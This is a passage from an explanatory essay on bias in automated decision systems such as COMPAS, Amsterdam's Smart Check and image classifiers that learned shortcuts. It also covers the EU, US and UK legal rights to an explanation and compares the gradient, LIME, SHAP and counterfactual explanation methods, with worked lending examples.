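Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, FNR is the share of reoffenders the tool misses, and PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The tool correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the number of wrong flags per correct one, gives the share of the group it flags wrongly. Dividing that by 1 − p gives the false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different p, their FPRs must differ. The only exception that matters is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly. In the Broward data, p was 51% for black defendants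 and 39% for white defendants, so no adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both ProPublica and Northpointe.

The proof doesn't show which measure should take priority. Chouldechova shows that unequal error rates cause disparate impact when a high rating brings a harsher penalty, and pre-trial detention is at least close to such a penalty. Where a high rating brings extra support, a wrong flag may do little harm. The proof also cannot fix a problem with the label, which is that 51% and 39% are rates of arrest, not reoffending. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in p comes from policing, and predictive parity would carry that bias into the scores.

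### An image classifier that relied on a copyright tag

Some shortcuts involve no social group. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to count but was picking up cues from the people around him.) The classifier did very well on the test images, including those of horses. The researchers then computed heatmaps, a form of feature attribution that marks the parts of an image that contributed most to the output. For some horse pictures, the heatmap was strongest far from the horse, over a small tag in the lower left corner that named the photograph's source.

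About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag. When the researchers cut it out, the classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, and when they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the output changed from car to horse. High test accuracy had hidden the problem because the test photographs came from the same collection and had the same tags. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers of the PASCAL VOC competition and its many entrants had overlooked the tags for years.

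A neural network trained on the same photographs did rely on the horse and rider, but it used a different shortcut for aeroplanes. It recognised them partly by the padding that software had added at the edges to make the pictures square, which in aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue sky. The researchers missed this when they checked heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye, and found it only with a program that sorts heatmaps into clusters. Later work found more such shortcuts. For example, *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a network that used Chinese-character watermarks to recognise cartons.

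Medical models also take shortcuts, and these can harm patients. One model predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma, because hospitals had treated those patients more intensively. *A bias evaluation checklist* mentions a stroke model whose predictors included sinusitis, accidental injury and screening for colon cancer. These have little to do with strokes, but they identify people who see doctors often.

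### Amsterdam's welfare model

The Dutch scandals were well known by the time Amsterdam built Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. The city wanted fewer, better-targeted investigations and no bias against vulnerable groups. Its developers left out gender, nationality and age, avoided likely proxies such as postcodes, and settled on 15 features, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. In 2025 a group of news organisations published an examination of the model. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the methods they used.

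The model was biased anyway. When the city tested it on recent applications, it was almost twice as likely to flag an applicant wrongly if the person had a non-Western nationality. How bad the problem looked depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports give these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all applicants flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
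| Share of all applicants flagged wrongly | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

By the last measure, Dutch applicants had grounds for complaint. As in the COMPAS dispute, which group appeared to be disadvantaged depended on the measure of fairness. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly.

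To do this, it reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had merited investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. It did the reverse among cases that had not merited investigation. Most of the gap disappeared, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the model's existing tendency to wrongly flag full-time parents.

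Then the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications from June to August 2023, and the bias reappeared, reversed: the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, with hardly any increase in the share of cases worth investigating. The city cancelled the project that November, after spending an estimated €500,000.

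Lighthouse Reports has a plausible explanation for why the model flagged too many people. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so the model's cut-off was probably too low. Lighthouse Reports has no such explanation for the reversal, though chance may account for some of it in a pilot of this size.

Amsterdam also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they bring in a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. After the pilot, the city went back to relying on its caseworkers.

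### Whether opacity is what hides bias

Bias can go unnoticed even in a model that people can inspect. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose output is a sum of separate contributions that developers can plot and read, and the city gave journalists the code. The model was still biased, and a count of wrong flags in each group exposed this. In medicine, doctors long used formulas that openly included race. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that Black patients had been going undiagnosed in lung testing, but a panel of the American Thoracic Society did not advise against taking race into account in these tests until 2023.

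Researchers can compare a model's outcomes even when its workings are secret, as ProPublica did with COMPAS without seeing the formula. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag likely fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The DWP withholds even the model's name from the public record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The department's own analysis in February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. These became public when campaigners obtained the analysis under freedom-of-information law, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. In 2026 the DWP was trialling another model to select existing claims for review, and some of its criteria are also confidential, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests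 AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

In several cases bias went unnoticed because nobody had measured it or nobody had published the result. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested for disproportionate flagging, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. The auditors of the Latin American child-welfare model found systematic disparities and delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that had commissioned it never released it.

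The copyright tag is much better evidence that opacity hides faults. Comparing outcomes between groups requires choosing the groups first, and nobody had thought to compare photographs with and without a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* argues that such faults are very hard to find in a black box, but that explaining the model's output for a single test image can sometimes be enough to reveal them. The same difficulty arises with groups of people. Hans de Zwart, an adviser to Amsterdam who opposed Smart Check, warned that a model with equal error rates for migrants overall could still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain postcodes. Ten yes/no traits define 1,024 such combinations, and most of them would contain too few people for a reliable error rate. Still, someone looking through the horse photographs could have found the tag without an explanation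 of the model, and the tests that confirmed the fault needed only altered images and the classifier's outputs.

Opacity also makes it harder to learn why a gap exists. ProPublica estimated that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher COMPAS score, even after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later offending. But that estimate depends on how ProPublica's statistical model handles age and criminal history, and outsiders could not check this against the real formula. Publishing the formula might have settled the question, since COMPAS seems to be opaque more because it is secret than because it is complex. Most of its 137 questions play no part in the risk score, according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*.

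The people affected by bias have the least chance of noticing it. A refused applicant knows only about her own decision. She has no list of other applicants or their ethnic groups, so she cannot work out a refusal rate. O'Sullivan argues that without a rationale she has almost no way to challenge the outcome. If she asked the lender for its reason in the postcode example, a faithful answer would be that she lives in N, but she would still need to know the 18% and 42% figures to see why that matters.

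## What regulators and the public ask to have explained

In many countries, an applicant who is refused a loan has a legal right to ask the lender for its reasons, though she cannot work out its refusal rates. Many people worry about automated decisions. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and found that 55% were extremely or very concerned about bias in decisions made by AI. The figure was the same among AI experts, whom Pew surveyed separately, so unfamiliarity with the technology is probably not the cause. But Pew asked about bias in general, so the results don't show whether people who fear it want an explanation, a human decision-maker or an outright ban.

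Consumer groups have specifically asked for explanations. BEUC, a federation of more than 40 European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that without insight into a decision, people cannot tell whether it was justified, find errors in it or challenge it.

Legislators and regulators have asked for three different things, which people often confuse. The lender that used postcodes, for example, refused 42% of group B but only 18% of group A. An applicant wants the reasons for one decision, and "you live in N" may be a true answer. A supervisor wants an account of the system, including how the lender built, tested and monitors the model. An equality body wants evidence about discrimination, which here means the two refusal rates and the lender's reasons for using postcodes. A good answer to one of them may not help the others.

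| Demand | European Union | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasons for one decision | data-protection law, the consumer credit directive, Article 86 of the AI Act | Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B |
| An account of the system | data-protection authorities' powers; AI Act duties, mostly from December 2027 | bank regulators' guidance on model risk |
| Evidence about discrimination | discrimination law; AI Act bias checks from December 2027 | Regulation B until 2026; the Fair Housing Act for home loans |

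### The right to an explanation in EU data-protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

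Lawyers disagreed for years about how much explanation the GDPR guarantees. It mentions a right to an explanation only in a recital, a part of the preamble that guides interpretation but creates no rights by itself. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, describes a split between scholars who saw only a limited right to be informed and those who saw a full right to an explanation. Some courts accepted a global explanation. The Amsterdam court of appeal required a company to disclose only the weights that its factors carried across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. Such weights can mislead an individual. Górski points out that a model may give income half the weight overall while credit history decides a particular case.

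The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, has since closed some of these gaps, including one between credit agencies and lenders. SCHUFA, a German agency, calculates credit scores, and banks use them to make the formal decision. If only the bank's step counted as a decision, the only party with a decision to explain would be the bank, which does not have the formula. The Court explained in *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) that the score is itself an automated decision if the agency's clients give it a determining role in granting credit.

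The leading case on what an explanation must contain is the court's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data-protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. The agency had told CK that it gave certain facts about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit standing.

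That explanation was short and easy to follow, but it did not fit the refusal. Vienna's city authorities still declined to enforce the 2019 ruling, saying the agency had told CK enough. She sued again, and the Viennese court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert listed, among other things, the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

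The Court of Justice asked for a shorter explanation. It recognised a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The company has to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because people could not readily follow them. The company must explain the processing even if it is complex. The court suggested that it might be enough to give CK a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

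The lender with two questions could easily meet this standard. It could tell its applicant with a short credit history and 50 points that a long history would have raised her score to 80, though it should also tell her which data it used. Saying that income and history count equally would be just as simple, but false. If the lender used a model with thousands of parameters, it would find it much harder to give an explanation that is both short and true.

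The Viennese court had also asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to verify the explanation. The Court of Justice held that the agency must explain the profiling it actually carried out, and why the result differed from the one it had sent her, but did not adopt the expert's list. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This requirement was incompatible with an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. When a company claims a trade secret, an official may therefore be able to check the explanation while the applicant cannot. The process is also slow, with more than five years between CK's victory in 2019 and the February 2025 judgment, which sent the case back to Vienna.

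Legislators have considered weakening Article 22 as part of a package of changes to EU digital law. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, opposed the proposal. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise text among member states left it out.

### New rules for consumer credit

The GDPR's right applies only when a decision is automated or a score largely determines it. A lender whose staff properly consider each application may fall outside it. Since 20 November 2026, borrowers have had a broader right under a directive on consumer credit, which member states had to write into national law a year earlier, as EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023) records. Górski explains that Article 18(8) applies whenever the assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. Borrowers can then ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment,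 which must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask for a review.

According to a European Parliament summary, the directive also limits the data to relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and social networks do not count as an external source. This may exclude some proxies, though income and spending can be proxies themselves.

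Many loans fall outside these rules. The European Union (2023) excluded mortgages, most credit above €100,000 and, with some exceptions, agreements that already existed on 20 November 2026. CK would probably not have benefited, because the directive's definition of credit leaves out services that a company supplies continuously and the customer pays for in instalments, as with an ordinary phone contract.

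Górski complains that the content of the new right is "anything but clear". A lender might think it had explained the "logic" by stating that it used an AI system, listing the data, or sending a set of formulas. None of these would be enough under the judgment in CK's case, which is the obvious guide because the new right's wording is close to the GDPR's.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, contains its own right to an explanation in Article 86. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III to the Act, such as one for credit scoring, hiring or access to public benefits. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of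 the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act can apply even when a human is involved in the decision. If a welfare caseworker stops a payment after reading a model's warning, the claimant could ask what part the warning played. But the article requires an explanation of the system's role and of the decision, so an organisation might argue that it need not explain how the model produced the warning.

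It is uncertain whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the duties for high-risk systems. For Annex III systems, these sections now start to apply on 2 December 2027. The legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and none of the exceptions in the amended Article 113 mentions it, so formally it has applied since August. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* also shows the general date as unchanged for provisions without a date of their own.

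However, Article 6(2), the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in the postponed part. A lender could argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system and so owes no explanation. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring, and that legislators could have explicitly postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to.

A transitional rule, Article 111(2), favours the lender. For high-risk systems already on the market or in use when the postponed rules start, the Act applies to operators only if the system's design later changes significantly. The Act's outright prohibitions apply regardless, as does a deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities to comply. On this wording, a private lender that installed a scoring system in 2026 and left its design unchanged might never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86.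 For now, an applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR or the credit directive.

Article 86 also applies only "to the extent" that other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring at all, but this seems too sweeping, because other law may not cover every credit decision. The consumer credit directive does not cover mortgages, for example. If a bank employee weighs the score against other evidence before refusing a mortgage, Article 15(1)(h) may not cover the refusal either, and Article 86 could then apply.

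BEUC wants organisations to provide explanations without being asked, and to give prompt reasons when they refuse to provide one. It also wants explanations to help people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight, so that they can complain to the authorities. Prompt reasons would be useful, but an explanation of one decision is a poor way to detect biased training data. For example, an applicant who learns that her postcode counted against her still doesn't know how the lender tested its model.

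### What supervisors can demand in the EU

Supervisors can work with much longer explanations than applicants can. They can read technical documents, order tests and hire specialists. Under the GDPR, data-protection authorities can already obtain all the information they need for their tasks. The AI Act will add duties to document high-risk systems, manage their risks and arrange human oversight. Górski notes that the authorities that enforce the Act can get access to source code. Equality bodies can request documents through those authorities, which must ask the company for them where necessary. But some of these documents may not exist until the duties begin in December 2027.

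To check for discrimination by comparing refusal rates across ethnic groups, a lender must know or estimate applicants' ethnicity. Ethnicity is among the special categories of data that the GDPR protects most strictly. Article 4a, which the 2026 regulation inserted, lets companies use such data to find and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must limit access to the data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. An earlier version of this permission covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers organisations that use those systems, and it applies to other kinds of AI as well.

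A lender may now run the check that would reveal the 18% and the 42%, but the AI Act does not yet require it to. Article 10, which will oblige providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, has been postponed. The ban on sharing the data appears to stop the lender from giving it to journalists or outside researchers, though the lender could still publish the rates.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

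The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires specific reasons, so "you did not reach our minimum score" is not enough. According to the official interpretation, the reasons must match the factors the lender actually considered or scored and include every principal one, but more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The standard is lower than the one in CK's case in one respect, because the lender does not have to tell the applicant how a factor counted against her. The lender could give the applicant with 50 points "length of credit history" as a reason without telling her that a long history was worth another 30.

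Under the official interpretation, lenders can use more than one method to pick the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose an applicant has 10 points for income and 5 for credit history. People who only just passed average 25 and 15, so she is 15 points short on income and 10 short on history, and income is the main reason. All applicants average 18 and 20, so by that comparison she is 8 short on income and 15 short on history, and history is the main reason. Either reason would be lawful and true to the scoring, but she would try to fix different things depending on which one the lender gave her.

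The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 on how these duties apply to algorithms. In its view, a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and ticking the nearest item on a sample form is not enough if the real reason is not listed. The CFPB has withdrawn much of its older guidance since 2025. But these circulars only interpreted a duty in the Act and the regulation, so a lender would be unwise to use complexity as an excuse even if they are no longer in force.

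Lenders must still give reasons for a refusal, but in April 2026 the CFPB ended their liability for disparate impact under Regulation B. Under the old rule, a lender might have to justify its use of postcodes once someone showed a gap in refusal rates between groups. The CFPB said the Act does not authorise such liability, and opponents challenged the change in court in October. Deliberate discrimination remains illegal, including through a proxy chosen for the purpose, but intent is hard to prove when training set the model's weights. Home-loan applicants can also use the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015. Other applicants will still get reasons, but under Regulation B they can no longer make much use of the refusal-rate figures that would show why those reasons matter.

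From 2011, US bank regulators sought an account of the system through guidance known as SR 11-7. They expected banks to have people other than a model's developers examine its reasoning and data, and to compare its predictions with what later happened. The guidance that replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 does not cover generative AI (models that produce text or images). A bank that uses a language model to summarise loan applications for its staff may therefore find no rule in it about checking the summaries, even though a misleading one could lead to a rejection.

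The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament loosened the British version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies now have more freedom to make significant decisions by purely automated means, with tighter limits where they use special categories of data. They must still tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. British courts may take the judgment in CK's case into account but are not bound by it. British discrimination law is now stricter than Regulation B. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Public bodies must also consider equality in advance.

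### Whether people are owed a justification as well

Górski thinks the usual technical explanations are the wrong thing to send to consumers. He relies on an old philosophical distinction between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the reasons that support it. A judge is expected to give the parties the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, but not an account of her mood or brain activity. A Polish court that relies on an expert cannot simply write that the expert has decided, and Górski would hold a bank that relies on a score to the same standard.

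Górski is right that a faithful explanation can leave the main question unanswered. An applicant who is told that the decision depended on her living in N will still want to know why the lender may consider her postcode at all, and a description of the calculation cannot tell her. European guidelines on the GDPR, which Górski quotes, partly address this by asking companies to explain why they consider a category of data pertinent. He also gives the example of an applicant aged 55 who would have got the loan at 50 or younger. The applicant cannot change his age, but the explanation may give him the basis for a discrimination claim.

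I would be more worried than Górski seems to be about justifications that have little to do with the computation.

Suppose the model refuses the applicant with 50 points because of her short credit history, but the lender tells her that responsible lending requires a margin between income and repayments, and that hers is too thin. This explanation is lawful, clear and similar to what a loan officer would say. If she responds with payslips, however, she will still score 50. The reasons in the lender's letter do not constrain its model, whereas a judge's written reasons have consequences whatever the judge privately thought, because an appeal court can overturn a judgment that its reasons do not support.

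In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union required the agency to explain the principles it actually applied, which rules out letters of this kind. "We weighed the facts about you equally" describes a fair procedure, but not necessarily the one the agency used.

Górski wants lenders to give a legal justification in addition to a technical explanation, and he warns that technical methods can misdescribe a model. But he accepts that the model's exact workings may stay hidden while the lender explains how the score fits into its procedure. He also suggests that language models could write the justifications, which he expects to be "seemingly convincing", with a layer of logical rules to guard against false statements. A convincing justification could still be wrong unless someone compares it with what the scoring model computed.

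His evidence also does not fully support his conclusion that justification is "the only path to genuine transparency". Some of the studies he relies on, including his own, tested technical explanations on lawyers, who found highlighted passages of text and similar outputs foreign to the way they work. That is a good reason not to send such outputs to borrowers, but it is not evidence against a sentence like "with a long credit history you would have had 80", which takes no training in law or mathematics to understand.

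A lender could satisfy both Górski and the court by basing its justification on the faithful explanation. It would tell the applicant that it refused her because her credit history is short. It would also tell her that, among earlier borrowers with a steady income, 50 in 100 with a short history repaid, compared with 80 in 100 with a long one. Finally, it would name the legal basis for using that fact. She could then dispute the record of her history, the repayment figures or the lender's right to use them.

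## How explanations are computed for a black-box model

To tell an applicant that it refused her because of her short credit history, a lender first has to get that reason from its model. The lender with two questions can find the reason in its table, but a lender that uses a neural network, or hundreds of decision trees that vote, needs a method for computing explanations. Four common methods are gradients, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. Each answers a different question, so they can give different explanations for the same refusal without any of them being wrong.

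A simpler version of the lender's model makes them easy to compare. It has no bonus for having both features, and its scores run from 0 to 1:

score = 0.5 × income + 0.5 × history

Income and history are again 1 or 0, and the lender approves anyone who scores 0.75 or more. Half of the applicants have a steady income, half have a long history, and having one does not make the other more likely. The average score is therefore 0.5. An applicant with a steady income but a short history also scores 0.5, so the lender refuses her.

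### Gradients

A gradient shows how fast the score would change if one feature changed slightly. Training uses slopes too, but those are slopes of the error with respect to the weights. Here the weights stay fixed, and the slopes are those of the score with respect to the features. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, define the gradient explanation of a model f at a case x as the full list of slopes:

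∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x<sub>1</sub>, ∂f/∂x<sub>2</sub>, …, ∂f/∂x<sub>d</sub>)

For the lender's model, this is (0.5, 0.5) whoever the applicant is. The calculation is quick for a neural network but normally requires access to its weights. It doesn't work for decision trees, whose output stays flat and then jumps.

A gradient measures only the effect of a slight change in an input. Suppose another lender's score is income divided by £40,000, capped at 1. An applicant who earns £50,000 scores 1, and the slope there is 0 because another pound would make no difference. The gradient therefore assigns income no importance, even though income is the only input the model uses.

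Integrated gradients, a variant, deals with this by starting from a baseline, a reference case for comparison, and averaging the slopes on the way from there to the applicant:

share of feature i = (x<sub>i</sub> − baseline<sub>i</sub>) × average slope along the straight line from the baseline to x

From a baseline of £0 to the income of £50,000, the slope is 1/40,000 for the first 80% of the way and 0 after that. The average slope is 0.8/40,000, and multiplying it by £50,000 gives income a share of 1, the whole score.

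Slopes can also differ sharply between nearly identical inputs. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes raw gradients as noisy and SmoothGrad as a way to sharpen images made from them. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many slightly altered copies of the input. A cruder variant, gradient times input, multiplies each slope by the feature's value. For the refused applicant, it gives 0.5 to income and 0 to history, so the explanation leaves out the only thing she lacked.

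### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, looks for a simple model that imitates the black box on cases close to the one in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. Like Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, it only needs to query the black box, but TREPAN's tree was meant to cover every case. The procedure has five steps:

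1. Describe the case in parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a text or the patches of an image.
2. Make variations of the case by switching off parts at random.
3. Run the black box on each variation and record the output.
4. Give each variation a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ is the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Fit a linear model g, with a limit on the number of parts it may use, that minimises the sum of weight × (black-box output − output of g)².

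The weights in g are the explanation. Using 5,000 variations, Ribeiro and colleagues explained an output of a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining an output of an image network took about ten minutes.

LIME can expose shortcuts that a classifier has learned. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly labeled 94% of new posts from the same collection. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned from the message headers, much as the horse classifier had learned from a copyright tag.

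The answer depends on the choice of σ. The choice makes no difference for the simplified lender, whose model is already linear, but it does for the original lender, whose scores are 20, 30, 50 and 80. For example, we can explain the original lender's score of 50 by using all four kinds of applicant as the variations and defining D² as the number of features on which each differs from the applicant who received that score.

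| Width σ | Weight of an applicant who differs on one feature | LIME's weight for income | LIME's weight for history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 30.4 | 29.6 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 35.4 | 24.6 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 39.8 | 20.2 |

In a narrow neighbourhood, the fit depends almost entirely on applicants who differ from her in one respect. Losing her income would lower her score by 30 points and gaining a long history would raise it by 30, so the two features look equally important. In a wide neighbourhood, all four applicants count about equally, and income looks twice as important as history. The model is the same in both cases, and nothing in it determines which width is right. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) points out that LIME's settings are chosen heuristically.

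A linear imitation leaves out interactions. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They also noted that some behaviour cannot be described in terms of the chosen parts. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of image patches will explain why. They suggested telling the user how well the linear model fits the variations, which would at least warn of strong non-linearity.

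Chance also affects the explanation, because the variations are random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argued that users should not overlook the uncertainty that sampling adds. A lender can check how much the explanation changes by running LIME several times on the same applicant.

### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) assigns each of an applicant's features a share of the difference between her score and the average score. Lundberg and Lee based it on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group has earned together. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Each employee is paid the average amount that her arrival adds to the profit, over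 all the groups that might already be there.

In SHAP the features take the place of the employees. Start by knowing nothing about the applicant, reveal her features one at a time, and record how far each one moves the expected score. Then average over every order in which the features could come. For an applicant with both a steady income and a long history, the expected scores are:

| What is known | Expected score |
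| --- | --- |
| nothing | 0.5 |
| steady income | 0.75 |
| long history | 0.75 |
| both | 1 |

With a steady income and an unknown history, the expected score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Income comes first in one of the two orders and second in the other, so its share is

½ × (0.75 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.75) = 0.25

History gets 0.25 by the same calculation. Adding both shares to the average of 0.5 gives her score of 1.

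For the refused applicant, learning that her history is short lowers the expected score from 0.5 to 0.25, and learning both facts gives 0.5. The shares are

- income: ½ × (0.75 − 0.5) + ½ × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.25
- history: ½ × (0.25 − 0.5) + ½ × (0.5 − 0.75) = −0.25

Her score is exactly average because her income raises it by as much as her history lowers it.

With M features, the share of feature i is

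φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected score when only those features are known. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. When the model has two features, this fraction is always ½.

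The original lender gave a 20-point bonus for having both features, and SHAP divides it by averaging what each feature adds over the two possible orders. An applicant with neither feature scores 20 points. If income comes first, it adds 30 points and history then adds 30. If history comes first, it adds 10 and income then adds 50. The averages are 40 for income and 20 for history, so each feature gets half of the bonus.

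Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only way to divide the score that has three properties. The shares must add up to the score, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. But the result takes v as given. Chen and colleagues note that each version of SHAP has these properties for its own v, so a lender cannot use them to choose between versions.

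An exact calculation needs v for every set of features. That means 4 sets for the lender and over a billion for a model with 30 features, so software usually estimates the shares or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model. Chen and colleagues count 24 algorithms. One of them, Kernel SHAP, follows LIME's procedure but replaces the distance weights. A variation that keeps s of the M features gets a weight of

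(M − 1) / [ (number of ways to choose s features from M) × s × (M − s) ]

This gives the most weight to variations that keep very few features or nearly all of them. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights and no penalty for complexity, the fitted linear model yields the Shapley values.

SHAP values do not show how a model's prediction would change if a feature changed. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, give the example of a doctor who uses a model of heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, and a chart of similar patients may show higher values for older ones. The doctor might conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk if he were older. But in one of their examples, raising the patient's age while holding everything else fixed lowered the predicted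 risk. The SHAP value for age rose, but the SHAP values of other features can also depend on age, and the chart did not show them. The doctor's conclusion is safe only if the model is at least approximately additive for patients like this one. Two quite different models can even give the same person identical SHAP values.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions. Their example is an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that she would have got the loan with £45,000. Ideally the change should be as small as possible, so the task is to

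find the x′ with the smallest distance from x such that f(x′) ≥ the threshold for approval

The refused applicant scores 0.5 and needs 0.75. Only applicants with both features reach that score, so the explanation is that she would have got the loan with a long credit history. An applicant with neither feature would need both.

With more detailed features there are usually several answers, and the closest one depends on how the lender measures distance. Suppose a score is income in thousands of pounds plus 5 points for each year of credit history, and approval takes 60 points. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and four years of history scores 50. If only one feature may change, she needs either £10,000 more income or two more years of history. If the lender compares the raw numbers, with income in thousands of pounds, two is a smaller change than ten, so the lender would tell her about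 her history. But the lender could instead divide each change by how much that feature typically varies. If incomes typically vary by £20,000 and histories by two years, the income change is 0.5 and the history change is 1, so the lender would tell her about her income.
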